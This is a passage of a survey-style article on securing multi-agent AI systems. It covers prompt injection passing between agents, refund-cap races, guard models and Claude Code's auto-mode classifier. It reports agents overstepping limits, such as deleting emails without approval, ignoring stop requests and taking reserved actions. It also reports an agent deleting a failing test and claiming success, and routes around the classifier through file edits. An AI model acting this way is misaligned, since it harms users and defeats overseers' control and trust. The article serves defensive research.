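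The request itself can also be harmful. Alsheich and colleagues tested the router on harmful requests that should have gone to an agent that would refuse. It sent 54.55% of them to an agent that complied, according to the paper's results table, or 64.77% according to its text. The other routers tested had higher rates, but both figures are far too high for a safety check.

### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

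CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. It never reads what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and does tasks such as summarising an email, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check a policy before each tool call.

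This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning its tool calls can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches. For the headphones, it could look up earlier refunds, add the new amount, and either pay or refer the case to staff depending on the total. Untrusted data can influence which branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

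Such an agent can respond to what it finds only through branches written in advance. A router that decides again after each lookup can handle surprises, but planted text can influence each new decision. CaMeL removes that risk, but as a result it cannot handle any situation that the privileged model failed to anticipate.

### Protected agents in an unprotected system

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built such a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contains a planted instruction.

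1. The orchestrator's privileged model writes a plan to get the applicants' details from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary.
2. The database agent follows its own plan, which is a single query. The planted instruction comes back as part of the result, and neither agent's privileged model reads it.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary, which still carries the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent.
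4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted text and adds a step to its plan. The agent sends the summary to the colleague and also to an outsider.

Every agent followed its own plan, and the attack did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. A check that compared the orchestrator's actions with its plan would have found nothing wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

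They also prove that the problem is general for systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions only from its parent. The proof assumes that the system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and that agents can pass on what a tool returns and use one result in a later request. If the agent with the tool has a child, it can put the tool's data into an instruction to that child. If it has a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can include it in the next instruction to the same agent. Untrusted data can therefore shape an agent's plan for at least one user request, though the proof doesn't imply that every request is vulnerable.

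Protecting each agent therefore protects the whole system only if no tool returns untrusted data, or if no instruction from one agent to another can depend on what a tool returned. Few useful systems meet the first condition, so Peters-Gill and colleagues enforce the second with a protocol called multi-CaMeL. Each request between agents has two parts, an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the notification agent's privileged model would read only an instruction to send the enclosed content to the enclosed recipient. The request would contain the summary as a sealed value, which the agent's program can send but its privileged model can't read.

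Giving each agent its own model call is a weaker kind of separation. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies systems in which language models direct several robots. It reports that attacks were less successful with separate calls than with one shared call, but some still succeeded.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator and several specialists share the tools. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

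| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but 0.2% of attacks, or about nine out of 4,745, all of which succeeded by boundary laundering. But the attacks came from a benchmark designed for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap between agents could target it in every attack. The averages also combine very different results from different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5.

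On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the agent saw the data, and some tasks turned out to need a step the plan lacked.

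The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current interpreter can miss some. For example, if a program marks a case as urgent whenever an email mentions a lawyer, the mark depends on the email even though it contains none of the email's words. The protocol also doesn't yet cover agents that share memory or message each other directly, as the shop's account and refund agents did when they bypassed the cap check.

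A fixed plan also can't enforce the refund cap by itself. If the plan is to pay the amount stated in a customer's email, an email that asks for $5,000 can get $5,000 paid without changing any step of the plan. CaMeL can handle this with a policy on the payment call, such as one that refuses any amount over a limit or from an untrusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without such policies to isolate control flow, so their results don't measure how well a policy would protect the amount.

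## Rules that must hold across many steps and agents

A policy on the payment call can refuse a $5,000 refund, but it can't enforce the monthly cap if it examines each call by itself. Suppose a customer who has had no refunds this month asks for $200 on three separate days. A check that rejects refunds over $500 but keeps no record of earlier ones approves all three requests, and the customer receives $600.

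Without memory, the only safe design is a lower limit on each request. If customers can make at most n requests a month, the limit has to be $500/n, which is $50 for ten requests. That would block the $120 refund for the headphones, and something would still need memory to count the requests.

Lotfi and colleagues describe the same problem on a 5G network. An agent that schedules capacity slightly lowers the priority of emergency services at each step. Every change passes its local check, but together the changes make the network miss a required recovery time, with no attacker involved. Lotfi and colleagues add that the usual runtime guards judge one action at a time and that enforcement still covers only single agents.

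### Two refunds at the same moment

A check that adds up past refunds can still fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose a customer has been refunded $300 this month and sends two requests for $200 each. Two copies of the refund workflow run in parallel. Both read a balance of $300, calculate $300 + $200 = $500, which the cap allows, and pay. The total is now $700, over the cap, because the second payment relied on an out-of-date balance.

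Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order in which the steps run. If n requests read the same balance B under a cap C, and each asks for the full remainder, the total reaches B + n(C − B). Ten simultaneous requests would bring this customer's total to $2,300. A check in the router leaves an unusually long time for a race to occur, because the refund agent still has to read its task and write the payment call after the router has approved it. That takes seconds, but it can take hours if the workflow pauses.

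The remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in one atomic operation, meaning that no other request can read or change the total while it runs. Let P be the amount paid to the customer this month without human approval, and H the amount on hold for refunds still under way. A refund of amount a then takes three steps:

1. In one atomic operation, the database adds a to H if P + H + a ≤ 500. Otherwise it refuses the refund.
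2. The payment function pays the reserved amount.
3. If the payment succeeds, the database moves a from H to P. If it definitely fails, the database subtracts a from H.

The first $200 request passes because 300 + 0 + 200 = 500, and H then becomes 200. The second fails because 300 + 200 + 200 = 700, even though no money has left the account yet. P + H never exceeds 500, so P can't either.

If a payment times out, the hold has to stay until the payment provider's ledger shows whether the payment went through. Until then, the shop may turn away a customer it owes money to, but it won't exceed the cap. Each reservation also needs its own number so the provider can recognise a repeated request. The nightly job that paid for the headphones twice would then get back the first payment's result instead of paying again.

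### Five agents with one compensation budget

Agents can also break a shared limit when requests arrive one at a time and records of earlier payments are available. Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulation from the same set as the misrouted contract. One customer opens five tickets within a quarter, and a different agent handles each: support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent can pay the customer only once, and a finance agent reviews any payment over $20. Company policy caps compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but five individually permitted payments could total $100.

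The cap was in an employee handbook that the agents had to search for, and no tool enforced it. The agents could look up earlier payments, but a lookup took six simulated minutes, and their targets for closing a ticket ranged from six to ten minutes. Customer satisfaction scores rose if the agents paid enough and fell if they paid nothing. The customer, another model, never mentioned earlier payments without being asked.

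The researchers ran ten models three times each under mild and strong pressure to perform. In 47 of the 60 runs (78.3%), several payments that were each within an agent's limit together exceeded the cap. The rate was 70.0% under mild pressure and 86.7% under strong pressure, which added warnings from a manager. Every model exceeded the cap this way in at least two of its six runs, and five models did so in all six.

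In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the earlier total in its context, so ignorance of the earlier payments doesn't explain most of these failures. Only six of these agents had searched the policy, and only one mentioned the cap. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had used up the whole $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid $10, and then the service recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15.

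These rates come from agents that had incentives to ignore an unenforced rule, so they don't measure how often a check in a router would fail. As a repair, Ma and colleagues added a check to the shared function that pays out every credit. The check adds up the customer's payments from all agents and stops if the amount, customer, quarter or authority is missing. In 20 new runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, no total exceeded $40. The tickets still came one after another, so these runs didn't test the race.

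The repaired system had a different weakness, and an audit found related problems in five of the 20 runs. In one recurring pattern, the finance agent rejected a request for compensation and another agent then paid it under its own $20 limit. The new check did not block the payment because the total stayed under the cap. To prevent this, the system would have to record refusals as well as payments.

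### Five ways a rule loses its force

The handbook's cap had little influence because few agents looked it up. A rule can also be in an agent's context at the start and lose its influence later. Li and colleagues define constraint drift as the loss of a rule's "operational force" during a run. A rule has this force if it is available at the moment of action, attached to the authority behind the action, and specific enough to check against the action's real effect, and if it is possible to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action. They list five modes of drift and illustrate them with agents that write software.

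| Mode | What happens to the rule | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A summary or memory omits it or blurs it | "Do not delete outside auth" (the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | A permission widens as agents delegate work | Permission to read files becomes permission to edit the live configuration |
| Information-flow drift | Sensitive data crosses a channel that the rule should have closed | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents |
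| Accountability drift | The log doesn't show why an action was allowed | A record shows that a file was deleted, but not who authorised it |
| Utility-induced drift | The agent trades the rule for success at its task | An agent deletes a failing test, then reports that all tests pass |

The modes overlap, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they are more useful as a list of places to look than as a classification. Utility-induced drift differs from the other modes because reminding the agent of the rule may not help. An agent that deletes a failing test may still have the rule against doing so in its context.

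### Rules lost in a summary

Memory drift is the easiest mode to measure, because agents on long jobs regularly replace their own context through compaction. When the text approaches the model's limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. If the summary omits a rule that appeared only in the discarded text, the agent loses that rule.

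In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported that an agent built with OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails without her approval. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In her explanation, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent kept deleting emails after she had told it to stop three times.

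Accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. The cause is also less certain than the quotation suggests. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue adds that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one. Losing the first instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones.

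*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and almost the same instruction. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction, so its loss was the main cause. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the problem shrank, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

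*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) reports a larger experiment with seven models and nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. No model broke a rule when its full context was available. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of runs overall and in 43% of runs with the purchase limit. For five of the models, a judge checked whether the rules were still in the summaries. Agents broke none of the rules that were still there and 38% of those that were missing.

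Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as the purchase limit, but by only 6 points for rules the models had learned in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The refund cap is company-specific, since no model could learn from its training that this shop's limit is $500.

The summaries in this experiment were deliberately short, which made rules more likely to be lost. When Chen shortened the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The quality of the summariser also mattered. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke 7% of rules when the same model wrote its summaries, and 53% when DeepSeek's model wrote them.

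Rules in the system message, which the software usually doesn't compact, lost none of their effect in a smaller test. Copying the rule back into the context after every compaction also reduced violations to zero, and took only about 47 tokens (word fragments). A shop should do this with its cap, but that doesn't make the cap an invariant, since the agents that overspent in the compensation experiment had often read the figures they needed.

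Long coding jobs provide more realistic evidence. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth had lost 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the increase may come from a changing mix of models, because the models that compacted most often also lost more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, so newer models may well do better than either.

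These losses didn't cause the cheating that the researchers observed, because it began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the losses, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 269 constraints from 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. The next summary kept 81% of them overall, but it dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also recover many requirements by rereading its own files, whereas "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. A refund total that an orchestrator keeps only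 in its conversation could be lost the same way.

### Rules lost in delegation

A handoff resembles compaction, because the orchestrator restates the task for an agent that may never read the original request. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects limits on an agent's authority. In each of 600 office tasks, a user asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, the agents should check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but not issue it. The agents have the tools for both the preparatory work and the reserved actions, and nobody attacks them.

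| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | about 85% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors above workers, all depths | 11.7% | 97.1% |
| One level of supervision | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Three levels of supervision | 19.8% | 98.6% |

These are averages over five models. The arrangement with a central supervisor, where designers like to put their safety rules, completed the most work and overstepped most often. Deeper hierarchies also made more handoffs and tool calls, so the increase can't be attributed to depth alone.

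Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the layer that restates instructions between the user and the agents with the tools. When a rule was lost or weakened, it happened at the first handoff more than 70% of the time, so the orchestrator was usually responsible. But their figures suggest that lost or weakened rules explain only a small part of the unauthorised actions. With three levels of supervision and Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, while a judge found the rule missing or weakened in only 1.3%. For the four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the averages were 24.5% and about 3.6%. Even if every lost or weakened rule had led to an unauthorised action, the agent would still have had the intact rule in at least five in six of the tasks with unauthorised actions.

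GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, lost the rule in nearly half of its runs but seldom overstepped, apparently because the worker agents were cautious anyway. When the researchers kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, unauthorised actions in the supervised arrangements rose from 1.0% to 24.9% of tasks. Companies have a strong financial reason to combine models this way, and testing the lead model alone would not reveal the danger.

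### An admission check with its own memory

Li and colleagues propose keeping critical rules outside the conversation, as data that a program consults before each critical action. Someone first turns each rule into a signed record with an exact condition, a scope, a priority, an expiry time and a version number. A governance layer stores these records along with the agents' permissions, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and a list of revoked permissions. It also issues a digest, a short code calculated from all the stored data and the log of past decisions, so any change to the rules or the log changes the digest.

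An agent that wants to act submits the proposed action, the digest it has been working from, its delegated permission and any supporting evidence. The program works out the action's effects, such as which files it would delete or where it would send data, and then makes six checks:

1. **Fresh state.** The agent's digest must be current, so an agent that missed a new rule can't act.
2. **Delegated authority.** The permission must belong to this agent and task, and nobody may have revoked it.
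3. **Scope.** The effects must fall within the permission. An agent that may write only to the login code can't edit the live configuration.
4. **Information flow.** The labels and budgets must allow the data to go where the action would send it.
5. **Rule predicates.** The condition in every active rule must hold for the action's effects.
6. **Evidence.** The agent must supply whatever justification the rules require, such as a failing test that a patch is meant to fix.

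The program carries out the action only if all six checks pass. It logs the decision either way, and each log entry includes a code that depends on the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry leaves a visible mismatch.

For the refund cap, the budget would be $200 after $300 in refunds. The digest helps with the race because the first refund adds a log entry, which makes the second request's digest out of date. But the published steps don't specify when the refund is deducted from the budget. Unless the deduction happens in the same atomic operation as the checks, the second request could get a new digest and pass. Requiring an exact match would also be awkward in a busy system, since every logged decision would invalidate every other agent's digest.

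Li and colleagues prove an invariant for this design: any critical action that takes effect was admitted under the current rules, with valid authority, a permitted flow of data and recorded evidence. The proof is short because the program never carries out an action that fails a check. Nearly all the difficulty is in satisfying the proof's four assumptions. Two are standard in cryptography: nobody can forge a signature or find two different inputs with the same hash (the code that identifies a record). The other two are much harder to satisfy.

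One assumption is that every critical action goes through the program. This is complete mediation again, and the proof doesn't establish it. If the nightly retry job calls the payment provider directly, the invariant doesn't apply to its payments.

The other is that each rule's condition gives the right answer about an action's real effects. This is easy for a refund, because the customer and the amount are fields in the payment call, but it can be impossible for a shell command. If a command deletes a named test file, its effect is clear from the text. But a command that runs a script can do anything the script contains, and no program can predict what every possible script will do. Li and colleagues recommend treating an uncertain effect as a reason to revise the proposal, run it in isolation or ask a person. This preserves the guarantee, but it could slow coding agents considerably because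 they run scripts constantly. Some rules, such as Li and colleagues' example "be careful with this data", also have no exact condition, and they would leave these to policy text or human review.

Their replay of the AgentLeak runs tested only the information-flow check and the log, so there is no comparable evidence for delegated authority or scope. The results depended heavily on how the rule was worded. A strict policy removed all forbidden data but also everything the user was entitled to receive. A policy that distinguished between fields kept all the permitted information but let through forbidden data at a rate of 1.7%.

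### Where to keep the total and the rules

Xu and colleagues compared two places to keep a user's limits. In both designs, a separate model reads the original request and writes a policy with one rule for each tool. Each rule sets what the tool may be used for and whether it is available immediately, only after approval, or never. A monitor then allows, pauses or blocks each call, following the stricter of the two conditions. In the first design, the policy stays in a central store that the agents can't change. In the second, each agent passes the policy on with the task and may narrow but not widen it.

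Passing the policy along eliminated unauthorised actions because agents couldn't predict what later agents would need and narrowed the policy too far. The monitor blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The central store blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. It reduced unauthorised actions with every model but didn't eliminate them, partly because the test approved every paused call automatically. It also relies on a model to interpret the user's request correctly, while a shop with a written cap of $500 doesn't need a model for this.

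A router that enforces the refund cap needs more than the cap and a balance.

| What to store | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Amounts paid and on hold, by customer and month | Two parallel requests for $200 bring the total to $700 |
| Each approval, with the person, the refund and the amount | An agent reuses an approval for a different refund |
| Each refusal | Another agent pays a request that staff have rejected |
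| The current cap and its version | A workflow that started yesterday applies yesterday's limit |

These records belong in one database that every router, agent and scheduled job shares, and none should exist only in a model's context. If two orchestrators kept separate totals, each would allow the customer $500. The agents must not be able to edit the records. Even a correct database can't show that two accounts belong to the same person, so the shop has to decide what counts as one customer.

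The router can still make the decision. It reserves $120 for the headphones and gives the refund agent the reservation number, and the payment function refuses any call that lacks a valid number or asks for a different amount. This closes the gap between approval and payment, but only because the payment function checks each call. The payment function could just as well make the reservation itself, and then the same limit would also apply to refunds that bypass the router.

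## Guard models as an alternative or an addition

The payment function can enforce the cap because every refund has a customer number and an amount to compare with a record. Other rules don't involve values that a program can compare. For example, the shop might forbid its mail agent to promise compensation without approval. "We'll make it right on your next order" could be such a promise or just politeness, and a list of forbidden phrases can't determine which. A guard model can at least try to judge, and according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), developers can add one without changing the model it assesses.

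### What a guard reads and returns

Early guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, classify a single prompt or reply. A guard for agents needs more context, because the same tool call can be routine in one task and harmful in another. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard that uses this context. Before each tool call, it receives the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, every earlier action with its result, and the proposed call. It classifies the call as safe or unsafe and separately reports whether the context contains a source of risk, such as a planted instruction, and if so, what type. The two outputs are separate because an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it has done nothing unsafe. The guard can also review a finished run and identify the step that went wrong.

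Unsafe runs are too rare in practice to train on, so the researchers generated them. Their software picks a type of risk and some tools, then has models write a run in which one marked step is unsafe. It keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to finish. Another run uses the same tools harmlessly, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

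The guard was first trained on 3,000 worked examples, after which it blocked too much. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with half a point for the right verdict and another half for also naming the right risk. This stage gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was getting wrong more often. After this training, its accuracy on the two classes differed by 8 points, compared with 13 under the standard version of the method.

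### Four places to put one

| Where the guard sits | What it might catch in the shop | What it can't examine from there |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | An obvious attempt at fraud | Instructions hidden in tool results |
| Messages between agents | The account agent forwarding a whole customer record | A payment that no message set off |
| Tool calls | A refund to a bank account the customer never mentioned | What a script does after it starts |
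| Final output | A reply that contains another customer's address | Money the shop has already paid |

A guard model doesn't inherently cover more paths than a router, since each covers only the paths where a developer has placed it. However, a guard in front of the payment function reads the finished payment call, which the router's check can't do.

A guard model enforces a rule less accurately than code does if code can express the rule, as it can with the refund cap. For a rule about meaning, it is fairer to compare the guard with a router that is itself a model. Both can make mistakes, but the guard has only one task, so developers can train it for that task and count its errors separately.

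A guard model has only the information the developer supplies. The full history of a run usually includes more than the router had when it made its decision, but it leaves out events in other conversations, such as a refund paid an hour ago. A longer history also contains more text that an attacker may have written.

### Error rates on agents' work

Guard models designed for conversation miss many unsafe agent runs. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested two versions of Llama Guard on complete runs from two agent products. Llama Guard 4 missed 40% of the unsafe OpenClaw runs and 66% of the unsafe Codex runs. Llama Guard 3 missed about 60% and 90%, respectively. Llama Guard 3's scores on Codex imply that it raised no false alarms there, but that is easy to achieve because it flagged almost nothing.

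Guards trained on agents' work do better, though unevenly. Zheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of many of these guards on whole runs and on single steps. One of the benchmarks, ATBench, is especially hard. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces another guard, describes ATBench as 500 complete runs, each counted as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe action. Half of the runs are unsafe, so random guessing would score 50%.

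| Guard | ATBench | Average, three sets of whole runs | Average, two sets of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 71.2% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 65.9% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 64.6% | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard | 56.6% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.9% | 46.5% | 77.6% |

StepGuard got more than a quarter of the ATBench runs wrong, even though it had some advantage there because its training data follow that benchmark's list of tools and risks. The accuracy figures for single steps overstate how well weak guards perform, since most steps in one of the two sets are safe. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe steps in that set, but its accuracy still averaged 75.6% across both sets.

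A guard can be useful at this level of accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues attached StepGuard to working agents on two benchmarks with planted instructions, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' task completion rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Nearly a quarter of the attacks that would have worked without the guard presumably still worked with it.

Better training can't remove a guard model's errors when they come from missing information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and rebuild the program. The agent proposes a standard two-part command. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another with a different configuration file it also deletes the source code. A guard that reads only the request and the command receives the same text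 in both cases.

To measure this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the twins, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. A stronger general model blocked more of the harmful commands but also blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the project and gave the general model a short report of what had changed. With that report, the model blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins.

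This remedy works only for effects that software can undo. The sealed copy had no network access because nobody can recall data once it has been sent, and money can't be recalled either. But the guard can already read the recipient and amount in a payment call, so a trial run would reveal little more.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how well a guard will apply one organisation's rules. Lotfi and Karim point out that most agent benchmarks include no concrete policy. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability more directly with 40 scenarios, each under four different states of authorisation. A shop could copy the method by giving its guard the same $600 refund request with and without a manager's approval. If the verdict is the same both times, the guard is responding to the size of the refund rather than applying the approval rule.

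### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks tend to contain about as many unsafe cases as safe ones, but nearly everything a working system does is safe. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 safe tool calls and 5 unsafe ones in a week, and a guard has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. On average, the guard raises 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms and catches 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 unsafe calls, so about 5 of its 105 or so alarms are real.

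In general, let π be the share of calls that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe calls the guard catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. A guard that missed nothing would still raise 105 alarms a week, 5 of them real. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the total to about 55.

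The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If every alarm goes to staff, they will find twenty false alarms for each real one and may stop reading carefully. If an alarm blocks the call and the agent tries another way, each false alarm does less harm, but the harm still adds up over a long job. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a job of 100 safe calls has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one wrongful block.

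### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead.

The classifier works in two stages because of the arithmetic above. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model reasons through the case at length only if the first stage flags an action. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

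| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the shop's 10,000 safe calls and 5 unsafe ones, the first stage alone would raise about 855 alarms. Both stages together would raise about 44, of which about 4 would be real, but the full system misses more than twice as many unauthorised actions as the first stage alone. Its 17% miss rate is also a rough estimate based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

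Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack. Without the removed text, the classifier can't determine some facts, such as whether an agent that cancels a job by number got the number from a database or made it up. However, Anthropic found that including that text made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions.

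In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. It is hard to interpret what a request permits, and a fixed rule would do no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes cases that the classifier got right. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule could block either action only if someone had anticipated it.

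Claude Code's auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the project folder without review by the classifier, on the grounds that edits are easy to inspect and reverse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this exemption when a user's request leaves the target or the scope unclear. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% bypassed the classifier. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions overall. Among the actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and had a 31.9% false-alarm rate. The miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%. In those tasks, agents got the same effect by editing a file when the expected command was unavailable.

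These rates are far worse than Anthropic's because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. They also date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But they show a way around the check that would remain even with a better classifier.

The classifier also runs when an orchestrator delegates part of a job to a subagent. The subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, so anything in it appears to have the user's authority. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handoff, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for, and it can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case planted text took it over partway. If this second check finds a problem, it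 can only attach a warning to the results, which the orchestrator's model may or may not act on.

Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, adds that the classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so this check fails closed. The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

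Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, after comparing it with human reviewers. In its study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who were. But their block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's didn't change.

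The company's results on prompt injection are less informative about the classifier. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models without auto mode, so there was very little for a guard to prevent.

### Sending each threat to a specialised guard

One guard may also struggle to learn many unrelated rules at once. Telling a rude message from hate speech, for example, has little in common with telling an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five small guards, called experts. These cover agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as harassment. A router reads each conversation and selects the experts that should examine it, which may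 be several or none. The system combines their findings and reports the conversation as safe if no expert finds a violation.

The researchers tested this system, RouteGuard, on a benchmark of 32,460 conversations and agent runs from nine older data sets. Three language models labelled every sample, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. The researchers left two of the data sets out of training to test the system on unfamiliar material.

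| | Familiar sources: safe or unsafe | Familiar sources: type of threat | New sources: safe or unsafe | New sources: type of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, largest router | 89.2% | 72.2 | 87.1% | 53.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, retrained | 89.0% | 71.8 | 81.5% | 23.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | 88.2% | 70.4 | 84.8% | 46.4 |

The columns for type of threat give an F1 score out of 100, pooled over all 15 categories of violation. Specialisation barely helped on familiar sources but helped more clearly on new ones, particularly in identifying the type of threat. The expert for agents' actions benefited most, with an F1 of 94.4 in its own field, against 80.6 for a single general guard of the same size. That comparison counts only unsafe samples, so it doesn't measure how often the expert would wrongly flag safe work.

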